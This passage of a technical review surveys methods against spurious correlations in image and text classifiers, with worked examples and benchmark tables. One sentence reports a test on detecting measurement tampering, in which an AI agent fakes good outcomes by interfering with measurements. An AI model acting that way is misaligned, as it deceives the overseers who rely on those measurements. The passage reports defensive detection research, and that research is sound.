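3. Treat those combinations as if they were labels. For the (0, 1) images, add the average of −log p₁(0) − log p₂(1) to the loss, and do the same in reverse for the (1, 0) images.

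The remaining images add nothing to the loss. ACE therefore enlarges whatever small differences the heads already have. In most experiments, Daniels and colleagues gradually raised the number of selected images from zero during training. When one kind of conflict is much more common than the other, they select the most likely disagreements from a single pool instead of taking equal numbers of each kind.

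Training toward definite labels also pushes each head's decision boundary away from dense clusters of images. Daniels and colleagues expect this to favor human concepts because they assume that regions with few examples tend to separate such concepts.

### One thousand unlabeled images

Suppose that the target data consist of these 1,000 unlabeled images, while bird and background always match in training:

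| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 450 | 50 |
| Landbird | 50 | 450 |

The correct pair of heads, one for the bird and one for the background, disagrees on 100 images. The bird head predicts "waterbird" for half of the images and the background head predicts "water" for half, so if their predictions were independent, each of the four combinations of predictions would have 250 images and the heads would disagree on 500.

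| | Disagreements at the lowest possible loss | Penalty for the correct pair |
|---|---|---|
| DivDis | 500 | 0.53 bits |
| D-BAT | 1,000 | Unlimited as the heads become certain |
| ACE, assumed minimum 10% | At least 100 | 0 |
| ACE, assumed minimum 50% | At least 500 | Unlimited as the heads become certain |

With an assumed minimum of 10%, ACE selects 50 images for each combination, which matches the number of real conflicts. With a minimum of 50%, it selects 250 for each, so it also trains the heads to disagree about 400 images where the bird and background match.

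Daniels and colleagues prove the general version for two concepts. The correct pair of classifiers minimizes DivDis's penalty only if the concepts are independent in the target data, and D-BAT's penalty only if they always conflict there. It minimizes ACE's penalty whenever the assumed minimum rate for each kind of conflict is no higher than the true rate. But other pairs may reach the same minimum, so training may not find the correct one.

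It also explains a disagreement between the DivDis and D-BAT papers. *Agree to Disagree* calls mutual information "theoretically the wrong measure" and supports this with an experiment on points in a square, where minimizing mutual information produces a diagonal boundary that mixes the two features. But the unlabeled points in that experiment came only from the regions where the features conflict. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, these points covered the whole square, which makes the features independent, and DivDis found both boundaries.

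The harm from requiring too much disagreement depends on what else the network can use. Suppose one head uses the background and the other can use only rules based on bird and background, namely the bird alone, "both" or "either". In the 1,000 images, the bird rule disagrees with the background on 100, while the other two rules each disagree with it on 50. The bird rule also shares the least information with the background, 0.53 bits against 0.76, so both DivDis and D-BAT would favor it. Requiring too much disagreement does harm when the network can tell target images from training images by some other property, because the second head can then disagree on the 900 matching images without losing accuracy in training.

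### Choosing a head with a few labels

DivDis ranks the target images by how much the heads' predictions differ. A person labels the top m images, and the head with the highest accuracy on them is kept. Lee and colleagues used 16 labels by default. For digits joined to photographs, one label was enough to choose the right head of two, while random sampling took up to 32.

In the example with 1,000 images, any one of the 100 conflicts would settle the choice between a perfect bird head and a background head. Someone labeling images at random would need 29 for a 95% chance of including a conflict. Lee and colleagues also derive a general bound for random labels. If the best of N heads has an error rate lower than the next best by Δ, then

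m = 2 · (log 2N − log δ) / Δ²

labels are enough to choose it with probability at least 1 − δ. Here N = 2, Δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, which gives about 880 labels, so the bound is very loose in this case.

A person can also choose between the heads without target labels by looking at heat maps of the training images. For the digit-and-photograph images, the heat maps showed that one head responded to the digit and the other to the photograph, even though both predicted the same label.

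On completely correlated Waterbirds and CelebA, DivDis with four labels had a higher worst-group accuracy than DFR or standard training with 128 labeled target images. But DivDis also used the unlabeled target set, which the other two methods did not. DivDis can therefore reduce the number of labels needed when there are many unlabeled images in which the core and spurious features conflict.

If no labels are available, averaging the classifiers' predictions at least shows which images are ambiguous. The D-BAT paper trained ensembles of four networks on five classes of photographs and tested them on photographs from other classes. The ordinary ensemble often gave its predicted class a probability above 0.9, while the D-BAT ensemble mostly stayed below 0.7. On the classes used in training, the D-BAT ensemble was slightly less accurate, at 91.2% against 92%.

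### Results when the correlation is complete

For their completely correlated datasets, Lee and colleagues used the original validation images, without labels, as target data. The table shows worst-group accuracies, with the spurious feature in parentheses:

| Task | Standard training | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| CelebA: mouth open (lipstick) | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
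| CelebA: attractive (smile) | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| CelebA: wavy hair (high cheekbones) | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| CelebA: heavy makeup (big lips) | 23.0% | 21.7% | 73.5% |
| MultiNLI (negation) | 22.8% | 39.8% | 71.5% |

DivDis did best on five of the six tasks, but it did worse than standard training on wavy hair. Chroma-VAE reached 53.1% on attractiveness in its own experiments, without any target images. Conditions on Waterbirds were nearly ideal for DivDis because bird and background are independent in the validation set.

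DivDis did poorly on the original CelebA task of recognizing blond hair, where the training data include minority images. Its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for JTT. One likely reason is that most women in CelebA are not blond, so gender alone fits the training labels badly. Lee and colleagues say that DivDis does not produce diverse heads when only one function fits the labels well. JTT's advantage also depended on tuning with group labels. When settings were chosen by average accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell to 40.6%, while DivDis stayed at 55.0%.

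The chest X-rays with drains give a more realistic test. Lee and colleagues measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a classifier scores a random patient with a collapsed lung above a random patient without one. The AUC rose from 0.717 to 0.737 for patients without a drain and fell from 0.904 to 0.902 for those with one. The gain is small, and the researchers chose the unlabeled images so that half showed a drain, which required knowing about the drains in advance.

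The D-BAT paper takes its unlabeled images either from the target distribution or from related data, such as digits joined to kinds of photographs that appear in neither the training nor the test set.

| Accuracy | Standard training | D-BAT, target images | D-BAT, related images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits joined to garments | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digits joined to vehicles | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
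| Tumor slides from a new hospital | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

These figures are for the better of the two networks, chosen with labeled validation data. Related images worked almost as well as target images for the garments but gave little improvement for the vehicles. DivDis reached 90.4% on the tumor slides, using unlabeled validation images from outside the training hospitals.

### Varying the share of conflicts

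Daniels and colleagues varied the mix rate from 10% to 100% on six completely correlated datasets. They trained two heads, used test labels to match one to the core feature and the other to the spurious feature, and averaged the two heads' accuracies on those features. DivDis did best at a mix rate of 50% and D-BAT at 100%, and both got worse away from those rates. ACE with an assumed minimum mix rate of 10% beat the other methods at a mix rate of 10%, but its accuracy declined as the mix rate rose. With an assumed minimum of 50%, ACE was the best method at mix rates of 50% and above but did poorly below that.

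Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, had found that DivDis and D-BAT worked best at the same conflict rates on images that joined digits to photographs. At other rates, accuracy fell by up to 30 points, and neither changing the weight on the disagreement term nor adding more heads restored it. Both methods approached chance as conflicts disappeared from the unlabeled data.

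The comparison with ACE may be unfair to D-BAT. Daniels and colleagues gave each of D-BAT's two networks half the batch size and half of a training schedule that lasted only five passes through the image data. The original D-BAT experiments on Waterbirds used 300 passes and a weight of 0.0001 on the disagreement term, while Daniels and colleagues used a weight of 0.15.

To choose ACE's minimum without labels, Daniels and colleagues suggest training with several values and measuring the loss on held-out data. In the 1,000-image example, the loss can stay near zero up to a minimum of 10%, but must rise beyond that because there are too few real conflicts to meet the minimum. The signal was strong on artificial datasets and moderate on Waterbirds and CelebA. However, they used test results to decide how large a rise should count, and the procedure requires many training runs.

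Daniels and colleagues also disagree with Lee and colleagues about how to tune DivDis. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy on labeled data from the training distribution was a good guide for choosing DivDis's settings on the ordinary Waterbirds dataset. Daniels and colleagues object that when the background is completely correlated with the label, a classifier that uses only the background has perfect accuracy on such data, and they found no correlation between DivDis's loss on this data and its test error.

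For the original Waterbirds, with its 240 minority images, they report the following:

| | Bird, average | Background, average | Bird, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, minimum 10% | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| ACE, minimum 50% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

ACE's lead over DivDis in worst-group accuracy is well within the variation between runs. Its clearer advantage is that its other head learned the background. Training that head on background labels raised ACE's worst-group accuracy to 75.6%, still far below DFR's 92.9%. Lee and colleagues had reported a much higher figure for DivDis on this dataset, 85.6%, after tuning it for worst-group accuracy.

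Daniels and colleagues also tested ACE on detecting measurement tampering, where a classifier has to distinguish outcomes that are actually good from ones that an AI agent faked by interfering with the measurements. ACE came within one point of the best specialized method on one dataset and clearly beat the simple baselines on another, but the specialized method did better on both.

### Architecture, pretraining and more heads

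Benoit and colleagues also tried DivDis and D-BAT with different architectures and kinds of pretraining, always keeping the best head. On completely correlated Waterbirds and on Office-Home, which contains household objects in different visual styles, the best network beat the second best by 10 to 20 points. No network was best on both datasets. ImageNet accuracy was not a reliable guide, because the network with the highest ImageNet accuracy did much worse than the best one in every case.

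Adding heads did not close these gaps, even though more heads could cover more of the possible rules. With the second-best network on Waterbirds, D-BAT's worst-group accuracy was 57.1% with anywhere from two to five classifiers. DivDis scored 49.4% with two heads and 48.4% with five, and it got worse when the researchers increased the number to 64.

They prove that diversity alone cannot guarantee a good classifier. For n target images, there can be 2n − 1 classifiers that all fit the training data and are each right on at most half of the target images, even though any two of them disagree on at least half. With two target images, for example, one classifier could get both wrong, another only the first and a third only the second. Any two of these disagree on at least one image, and none is right on both. With 1,000 images there could be 1,999 such classifiers. Methods that find a useful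 rule with only two heads must therefore benefit from the network's tendency to learn some rules before others.

That tendency interacts with the unlabeled data. Benoit and colleagues divided ten classes of photographs into two sets of five, which gave the true labels. They then took one alternative labeling that a simple fully connected network learns easily and another that ResNet-18 learns easily. In the training images, all three labelings agreed. In the unlabeled images, the true label was always the opposite of one alternative and unrelated to the other. D-BAT's accuracy was as follows:

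| Labeling that the unlabeled images reverse | Fully connected network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| The one that the fully connected network learns easily | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| The one that ResNet-18 learns easily | 55.4% | 77.0% |

D-BAT worked when the unlabeled images reversed the rule that its initial network had learned. Unlabeled data that suit one architecture can therefore be nearly useless for another.

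### Disagreeing about something else

All of these methods reward a difference in predictions, whatever causes it. The D-BAT paper warns that if telling the unlabeled images from the training images is easier than learning another feature, h₂ can use that difference as a new shortcut. If the target photographs come from a different camera, for example, the network could follow the background in photographs from the old camera and predict the opposite of what the background suggests in photographs from the new one. It would fit every training label and disagree with h₁ on every target image without learning anything about birds. A large network can do this more easily, which is one reason the paper gives for using very small weights on the disagreement term, down to one millionth.

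ACE reduces the pressure to disagree but has the same weakness. Suppose all training images were taken in daylight, but 100 of the 1,000 target images were taken at dusk, half of them over water. One head could predict from the background, and the other could do the same in daylight but predict the opposite class at dusk. They would disagree on 100 images, 50 in each direction, so ACE's penalty could be zero, as it is for the correct pair.

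Labels would not solve the problem with this pair of heads. If 90% of the dusk images have the usual background, the plain background head would match a person's labels 90% of the time and the other head 10% of the time. The person would therefore choose the plain background head, which would be wrong about every waterbird on land. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that heads can disagree based on unrelated features, and suggest penalizing the distance between the representations of training and target images. This might remove the camera or the dusk as a cue, but it would not determine which of the remaining features is core.

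### Diversity as a way to learn richer features

Diversity can also give the encoder more features, with another method used to select among them. *Rich Feature Learning via Diversification* (Leng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this without unlabeled target data. Its method, DOREEN, trains two or more networks at the same time, rewards them for learning different features, and concatenates their representations. A new head then predicts from the combined representation.

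The diversity measure is the determinant of a matrix of similarities between features. For two features with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², which is 1 if the features are unrelated and 0 if they are duplicates. The measure compares features within one network as well as across networks, since standard training often produces near copies. The loss as printed adds the determinant, but rewarding diversity would require subtracting it.

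On colored digits, the diversity of a standard-trained encoder's features rose briefly and then declined for the rest of training, as did the accuracy of a new head on images where color and label were linked differently. Leng and colleagues fitted these heads with V-REx, which looks for a classifier with similar losses in several training environments. On a version of the dataset with an extreme spurious correlation, accuracy was 49.0% with a standard-trained encoder, 51.5% with the joined features of an ordinary ensemble and 56.7% with DOREEN.

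Leng and colleagues also fitted heads with DFR on three realistic datasets. DOREEN's features raised average accuracy on tumor slides from 95.1% to 96.9% and worst-region accuracy on satellite images from 42.0% to 45.1%. On wildlife photographs, a score that weights all species equally rose from 23.2 to 24.4. These gains are not much larger than the one or two points that Izmailov and colleagues found for other training methods after refitting the head. Leng and colleagues did not compare DOREEN with DivDis or D-BAT because those methods need unlabeled target data.

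*Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) applies diversity to the last layer instead. It replaces the linear head with a set of classifiers that compare an image's representation with a learned prototype of each class. Each classifier is trained to focus on different features and examples from the others. On nine real-world datasets, the method often had higher worst-group accuracy than the previous best methods. It can be used without knowing the groups in advance, and it predicts with all the classifiers, so nobody has to decide which one uses the core feature.

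## Spurious features that the training groups do not record

DivDis, D-BAT and ACE need target images in which the core and spurious features conflict. Often such images are unavailable, and nobody has recorded which training images belong to minority groups or even what the spurious feature is. Several methods try to infer the missing groups from the training data. *ZIN* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) proves that this is impossible in general, because two processes with the core and spurious features swapped can produce exactly the same data. A method that infers groups therefore needs a further assumption, and it fails where that assumption is false.

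### Two explanations for the same images

For example, a dataset could contain 800 images of colored digits with two equally common labels. The digit's shape agrees with the label in 75% of the images, and its color agrees in 90%. Among images with the same label, shape and color are independent.

| | Color agrees with label | Color disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Shape agrees with label | 540 | 60 |
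| Shape disagrees | 180 | 20 |

In one explanation, someone draws a digit and labels it by its shape, but makes a mistake a quarter of the time. They then pick an ink color that matches the label nine times out of ten. Shape is the core feature here, and color is spurious.

In the other explanation, color is the core feature and shape is spurious. Someone picks an ink color, labels the image by that color with a 10% error rate, and then picks a digit that matches the label 75% of the time.

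For a shape s, a color c and a label y, the two processes give the probabilities

P(s) · P(y | s) · P(c | y) and P(c) · P(y | c) · P(s | y).

The shape-first and color-first processes both give a probability of ½ · P(s | y) · P(c | y). For an image with a matching shape, a mismatched color and a particular label, this is ½ · 0.75 · 0.1 = 0.0375, or 30 images out of 800. More images would not help distinguish the processes, because their distributions are identical. If the inks later change, the classifier should ignore color under the shape-first process and shape under the color-first process. A method that receives only these images and labels has to return the same classifier in both cases.

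The dataset contains plenty of minority images, so complete correlation is not the cause. Dividing the images and checking which feature is more stable does not help either, because the result depends on how we divide them. If we separate the 720 images whose color agrees with the label from the other 80, color is right 100% of the time in one part and 0% in the other, while shape is right 75% of the time in both, so color looks spurious. If we instead divide the images by whether their shape agrees with the label, color is right 90% of the time in both parts, and shape looks spurious.

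### What would settle the question

A record of where the images came from could help identify the process that produced the data. Suppose two studios supplied 400 images each. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both sets, while color agrees 95% of the time in one and 85% in the other. The link between color and label varies by studio while the link between shape and label stays the same, which points to the shape-first process.

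Lin and colleagues state two conditions for such an additional variable Z, which could also be a date or a location. If H is the remaining uncertainty about the label, measured as entropy, the core feature must satisfy

H(label | core, Z) = H(label | core),

so that Z says nothing more about the label once the core feature is known. For every spurious feature, on the other hand, some division of the data based on Z must reduce the uncertainty by at least a fixed amount. In the example, knowing the studio leaves the uncertainty given shape at 0.811 bits but lowers the uncertainty given color from 0.469 to 0.448 bits. Nobody needs to know in advance that color matters. But if the link between color and label were the same in both studios, the record would be useless.

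An assumption about the labels can also show which feature is core. If the core feature determines every label, a feature that disagrees with even one label cannot be core. In the original Waterbirds data, the bird always agrees with the label and the background disagrees in 5% of the images, so this assumption would identify the bird as the core feature. It would not help with the colored digits, where both features sometimes disagree with the label, or with completely correlated data, where neither feature does.

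### Is the spurious feature learned first?

Just Train Twice (JTT) and similar methods assume that a network learns the spurious feature first, so that a briefly trained network misclassifies mostly minority images. Qiu and colleagues tested this assumption on strings of +1 and −1, where they could control how hard each feature was to learn.

They used two kinds of feature. The parity of d entries is their product, and knowing some of the entries but not all of them is no help in predicting it. A staircase feature is +1 if

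x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂⋯x_d ≥ 0

and −1 otherwise. A network can learn it one term at a time, and each term makes the next easier to learn. Qiu and colleagues consider this closer to how networks learn from real data.

The assumption held when the spurious feature was a parity of 4 entries and the core feature a parity of 10. The network went through a phase of relying only on the spurious feature, and its mistakes in that phase identified the minority group well. With staircases of 10 and 14 terms, the network learned parts of both features at the same time, so it had no such phase. The researchers also built a harder version of Dominoes, with cat or dog as the core feature and truck or car as the spurious feature.

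They scored the inferred minority groups with the Jaccard index, which is the number of examples in both the inferred and the true group divided by the number in either. For example, a method that flagged 300 Waterbirds images, including 200 of the 240 minority images, would score 200/340, or 0.59. On the hard staircase and hard Dominoes data, neither JTT nor a similar method called SPARE ever scored as high as 0.5, no matter when the researchers stopped training the initial network.

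Debiasing also failed. Qiu and colleagues trained a new network with extra copies of the examples in the best inferred group from any stopping point, so a badly chosen stopping point cannot explain the failure. The new network's worst-group accuracy was 42% on the staircase data and 53% on Dominoes, where guessing would give about 50%. The core features were not too hard to learn, since networks trained on balanced data averaged about 88% and 85% across the groups, and refitting only the head of the biased network on balanced data gave about 81% and 78%.

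A spurious feature can do harm even if the network does not learn it first. Qiu and colleagues show that once part of the network uses the spurious feature as well as possible, the gradient for learning the core feature is multiplied by 4λ(1 − λ), where λ is the share of examples in which the two features agree. This factor is 0.36 for λ = 0.9 and 0.19 for λ = 0.95. In their experiments, even a spurious feature nearly as complex as the core feature slowed learning of the core feature. Such a feature lowers accuracy without producing a clear pattern of early mistakes.

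These datasets were designed to break the assumption, but it mostly holds on Waterbirds and ordinary colored digits. Qiu and colleagues argue that it holds there because the benchmarks are biased toward unusually simple spurious features. On the real datasets they tried, the inferred groups also matched the true ones poorly.

### A tree built from mistakes

Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, calculate how biased the initial classifier has to be. Let ρ be the share of training images in which the spurious feature matches the label, and suppose the classifier follows the spurious feature except in a fraction ε of cases. Minority images then make up

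(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

of its mistakes. With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, the share is 72%. With ε = 0.2 it is only 17%, and with ε = 0.5 it is 5%, the same as in the training set as a whole. The initial classifier is therefore useful only if it relies on the spurious feature almost completely.

Their method, the neural classification tree, keeps the inferred groups as part of the classifier:

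1. Train a network on the class labels for one to three passes through the data.
2. Within each class, assign the images it classifies correctly to an "easy" branch and the others to a "hard" branch.
3. Train the network to predict the branches, so that two classes become four outputs.
4. Repeat the division if a validation score supports it.
5. To classify an image, find the output with the highest score and report the class it belongs to.

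On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 18.6% after the brief initial training to 87.8% after the first division. The hard landbird branch received 82.2% of landbirds on water, while the easy landbird branch kept 92.3% of landbirds on land. In heat maps, the easy branches responded to the background and the hard branches responded to the bird.

The hard branches are less pure than these percentages suggest. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and only 184 on water. At the same rates, the hard branch would receive about 151 of the landbirds on water and up to 269 of those on land. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that in a very unbalanced dataset, majority images can outnumber minority images in a hard branch even if the error rate among majority images is small.

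The method did not improve worst-group accuracy on a set of handwritten digits where the task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9 and most of the 8s were missing from the training data. It reached 93.7%, compared with 93.9% for standard training. The initial classifier already recognized many of the 8s, so its mistakes did not single them out.

### Looking for clusters

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, infer groups from distances in the representation. Their method, Neutralizing Spurious Features (NSF), assumes that the spurious feature is stronger than the core feature, meaning that it varies over a larger range. In their simplified model, an image with label y has the representation

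(B·a, y, noise),

where y and the spurious feature a are each +1 or −1, B is the strength of the spurious feature, and a equals y with probability ρ.

Let B be 2 and ρ be 0.95, with +1 for waterbirds and for water. Leaving out the noise, the average waterbird is at (1.8, 1) and the average landbird at (−1.8, −1). A waterbird on land is at (−2, 1), which is 3.8 from the waterbird average and about 2.0 from the landbird average. It is closer to the wrong class, so NSF assigns it to the minority group. Li and colleagues prove that this separates the groups when

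(2ρ − 1) · B² > 1,

which is a simpler way to write their condition. At ρ = 0.95, B has to be above about 1.05. At ρ = 0.6 it has to be above 2.24, and at ρ = 0.5 no value is large enough.

NSF then averages the two groups within a class with equal weight. For waterbirds, (2, 1) and (−2, 1) average to (0, 1), which removes the background. The method learns to shift and rescale each coordinate so that images move toward the balanced average of their class, and finally fits a new head to equal samples from the two inferred groups. The worst-group accuracies were as follows:

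| | Standard training | NSF | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 91.1% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 84.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 68.1% | 73.1% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.1% | 79.5% | 69.9% |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 31.2% | 70.2% | 74.5% |

On the X-rays, average accuracy fell from 89.8% to 81.9%. On Waterbirds, rescaling the coordinates without resampling gave a worst-group accuracy of 87.9%, and resampling without rescaling gave 86.9%, so either step alone gives most of the gain.

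NSF avoids the impossibility result by assuming that the core feature always equals the label. This assumption fails when labels are flipped. A waterbird on water mislabeled "landbird" is also closer to the other class's average, so it looks like a minority image. If the spurious feature is weak, no minority images are closer to the other class's average, and NSF has nothing to correct. Li and colleagues list weaker biases as a limitation. Rescaling individual coordinates also works best when each coordinate carries mainly one feature, which Darbinyan and colleagues found to be only partly true of ResNet-50.

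The good result on Waterbirds may have another cause. Li and colleagues learn the rescaling on the validation set, which is balanced by background. If the class averages also come from that set, ρ is 0.5 and the theorem does not apply. Part of the gain could then come from using balanced images, even though the method never uses their group labels.

### Group labels used for tuning

Many methods that do not train on group labels still use them to choose settings, such as when to stop training the initial network or how much weight to give the examples it misclassifies. Whether a method works can depend on this use of group labels, as it did for JTT on CelebA.

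Papers are not consistent about reporting this. The main results table in *Let Samples Speak* lists JTT as using no group labels for validation, while Garg and colleagues list it as using them. Garg and colleagues also compare their tree with two methods that they class as using no group labels at all. GEORGE clusters the representations of a standard-trained network and then applies group DRO to the clusters. ExMap clusters heat maps and then refits the last layer. The worst-group accuracies, mostly taken from the original papers, were as follows:

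| | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 63.3% | 40.3% |
| GEORGE | None | 76.2% | 53.7% |
| ExMap | None | 92.5% | 84.4% |
| Classification tree | None | 88.0% | 86.1% |
| JTT | Validation | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| DFR | Validation | 92.1% | 86.9% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 90.7% | 89.3% |

Garg and colleagues tune the tree without group labels by dividing the validation images according to the branch the tree assigns them to and using the lowest accuracy among these inferred groups as the score. During training, the rank correlation between this score and the true worst-group accuracy was 0.87 on Waterbirds and 0.92 on CelebA, but only 0.43 on the digits with missing 8s.

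The score is an improvement over tuning with hidden labels, but it relies on the same assumption as the tree. If the initial classifier had learned the core feature, the hard branches would contain the images in which the core feature disagrees with the label. Good performance on those images would then raise the score, so tuning with it could select a classifier that uses the spurious feature.

### Predictive strength is not evidence of being core

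A spurious feature can be more informative about the label than a core feature. In the colored-digit example, color is the more informative feature whichever process produced the images, so ranking the features by mutual information would put color first even when it is spurious.

In *FiLoRA*, Chung, Han and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in three datasets that combine different kinds of input. MM-IMDb contains film plots and posters labeled by genre, and CREMA-D and RAVDESS contain recordings of actors expressing emotions. The researchers classed features as core or spurious and ranked groups of related features by mutual information with the label. Several of the top 20 groups were mostly spurious. In CREMA-D, for example, surface appearance and visual effects were more informative about the emotion than small facial movements.

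They also tested whether core features separate the labels better than spurious features do. They averaged the feature counts for each label and compared the averages using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become more different. Core features alone and spurious features alone gave nearly the same separation, and in some cases the spurious features gave more. Core features gave only slightly more separation when measured by the ordinary distance between the averages.

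This evidence is indirect because the separability test counts features that appear in model-written instructions about the examples and does not measure what a trained encoder represents. The counts do show that these statistics can fail to distinguish core from spurious features even when someone has already sorted them.

FiLoRA itself lets a user state which features to rely on. It leaves a pretrained model's weights W unchanged and adds a small trainable update ΔW_g for each group of features, such as plot content or visual appearance. A gate between 0 and 1, calculated from a written instruction I, scales each update:

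W′ = W + Σ_g gate_g(I) · ΔW_g.

Chung and colleagues measured how strongly the predictions responded to small changes in the gates:

| Instruction | Core gates | Spurious gates |
|---|---|---|
| Focus on core features | 0.184 | 0.071 |
| Neutral | 0.112 | 0.098 |
| Ignore core features | 0.069 | 0.153 |

FiLoRA's instructions changed which features mattered, but the researchers had defined the feature groups in advance. For part of the training, they also used substitute labels that another model had predicted from the spurious features. FiLoRA can therefore suppress a shortcut that someone can name, but it does not find unknown ones.

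### Two shortcuts at once

Training groups that record one spurious feature may miss another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the UrbanCars dataset to study this problem. The task is to tell city cars from country cars. The two shortcuts are the background and an object next to the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, and each matches the label in 95% of the training images. The paper found that methods that reduced reliance on one shortcut, including methods that had labels for only one, often increased reliance on the other.

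A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a classifier recognizes the type of car correctly 90% of the time, while the background and the object are each right 95% of the time, with independent errors. The best classifier for the training data adds up the log-odds of the three cues, which are about 2.2 for the car and 2.9 for each shortcut. Balancing the data by background reduces the background's weight to zero and leaves the other weights unchanged. The accuracies are then as follows:

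| | Using all three cues | After balancing by background |
|---|---|---|
| Both shortcuts correct | 100% | 100% |
| Only the background misleading | 90% | 100% |
| Only the object misleading | 90% | 0% |
| Both misleading | 0% | 0% |

Before the correction, the car and the background together outweigh a misleading object (5.1 against 2.9). Afterward, the object outweighs the car alone. Experimenters who had recorded only the background would see accuracy on images with misleading backgrounds rise from 85.5% to 95% and conclude that the correction had worked. Real networks do not weigh cues this neatly, but the calculation shows that the object can do more damage after the correction even if its weight does not increase.

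Methods that infer groups carry the same risk. If the initial classifier relies mainly on the background, the images it misclassifies are those with misleading backgrounds. Giving those images more weight leaves the object as useful for predicting the label as it was before.

Recording every shortcut quickly becomes impractical. Two labels and k two-valued shortcuts give 2^(k+1) groups, or 8 for UrbanCars and 2,048 for ten shortcuts. In UrbanCars, if the shortcuts are independent given the label, both are misleading in only 0.25% of the training images. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* proposes training several last layers, each on images altered to disrupt one kind of shortcut, and combining them. This needs no group labels, but someone has to list the likely kinds of shortcut. More recently, Chew and Wang's attention module averaged 89.7% on the minority groups of UrbanCars, but it needed balanced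 data.

### Saying what the labels are about

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, use a different kind of outside knowledge: the superclass, or the broader category to which all the labels belong. They point out that when every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land, the same images and labels could serve for classifying either birds or backgrounds. The superclass, "bird" or "background", distinguishes the two tasks.

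Their method, SupER, gives this word to CLIP, which produces a heat map of the parts of each image that match a prompt such as "a bird". SupER uses these maps to split the latents of a β-VAE:

1. Divide the latents into a relevant part and an irrelevant part.
2. Train a separate classifier on each part to predict the label.
3. Calculate a heat map for each classifier. Penalize the difference between the relevant classifier's map and CLIP's map, and between the irrelevant classifier's map and the reverse of CLIP's map.
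4. Discard the irrelevant classifier after training and predict with the other.

Like Chroma-VAE, SupER trains a classifier on part of the latents in order to discard that part. But Chroma-VAE assumes that the shortcut takes little space to encode, while SupER relies on the superclass. Because all the images share the superclass, the prompt does not reveal an image's class. Liu and colleagues argue that this also limits the effect of CLIP's biases.

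SupER was tested on Waterbirds at correlations of 95% and 100%. The last row of the table shows results for standard training and testing on images with the background removed.

| Worst-group accuracy | 95% correlation | Complete correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 64.9% | 46.4% |
| JTT | 86.4% | 61.3% |
| Group DRO | 87.2% | 56.5% |
| DFR | 89.7% | 48.2% |
| SupER | 84.4% | 79.7% |
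| Standard training, birds only | 85.6% | 83.0% |

Under complete correlation, SupER beat the best competing method by 17.6 points and came close to the result without backgrounds. Outside knowledge matters most here, because the bird and the background predict the label equally well in the training data. DivDis had reached 82.4% on completely correlated Waterbirds, but it used unlabeled target images and a few labels to choose between its heads.

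At 95% correlation, JTT, group DRO and DFR all scored higher than a classifier trained in the standard way on birds alone. Liu and colleagues suspect that researchers have tuned these methods too closely to the benchmark, which is plausible given how many of them use group labels for tuning. But the birds-only score is not a strict upper limit, because a better training method might get more out of the same images.

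SupER also did well on Spawrious, the computer-generated dog pictures. In the hardest version, where several breeds correlate with several backgrounds, its worst-group accuracy was 79.9%, compared with 54.1% for DFR, the best competing method in the table. Replacing "dog" with "animal" in the prompt lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 4.8 points across the six versions of the dataset, and averaging the heat maps of two or five prompts lowered it by about 2.5 points.

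Liu and colleagues also prove a result about which features to keep. In their linear model, two features have a correlation of r in training and none at test time, and only one of them generates the label. Suppose each feature is a single number with the same variance in training and testing. With n training examples and label noise of variance σ², the expected extra error is σ²/n if the classifier uses only the correct feature, and

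2σ² / (n(1 − r²))

if it uses both. With r = 0.9, the second is about 10.5 times the first, so an irrelevant feature is worth discarding. But if both features belong to the superclass and nobody knows which one generates the label, discarding the wrong one causes an error that more data cannot remove. With enough data, the safest choice is to keep both. SupER therefore discards everything irrelevant and uses a penalty on squared weights to spread the classifier's reliance over the relevant features.

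Keeping both is only the best choice under uncertainty, and it leaves some spurious features in place. For example, a bird's size belongs to the superclass "bird" even if it predicts the label only by accident, and a man's face in CelebA likewise belongs to the superclass "person". In UrbanCars, the word "car" excludes both the background and the object next to the car, so one prompt could in principle suppress both shortcuts without anyone listing them.

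SupER also requires the user to choose how much weight to put on matching CLIP's heat maps. On a set of photographs with four degrees of distribution shift, worst-group accuracy rose and then fell as this weight increased, and larger shifts required a larger weight. A user who does not know how the target data will differ, and has no group labels to measure worst-group accuracy, would have to guess the weight.

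## What is lost by predicting from core features alone

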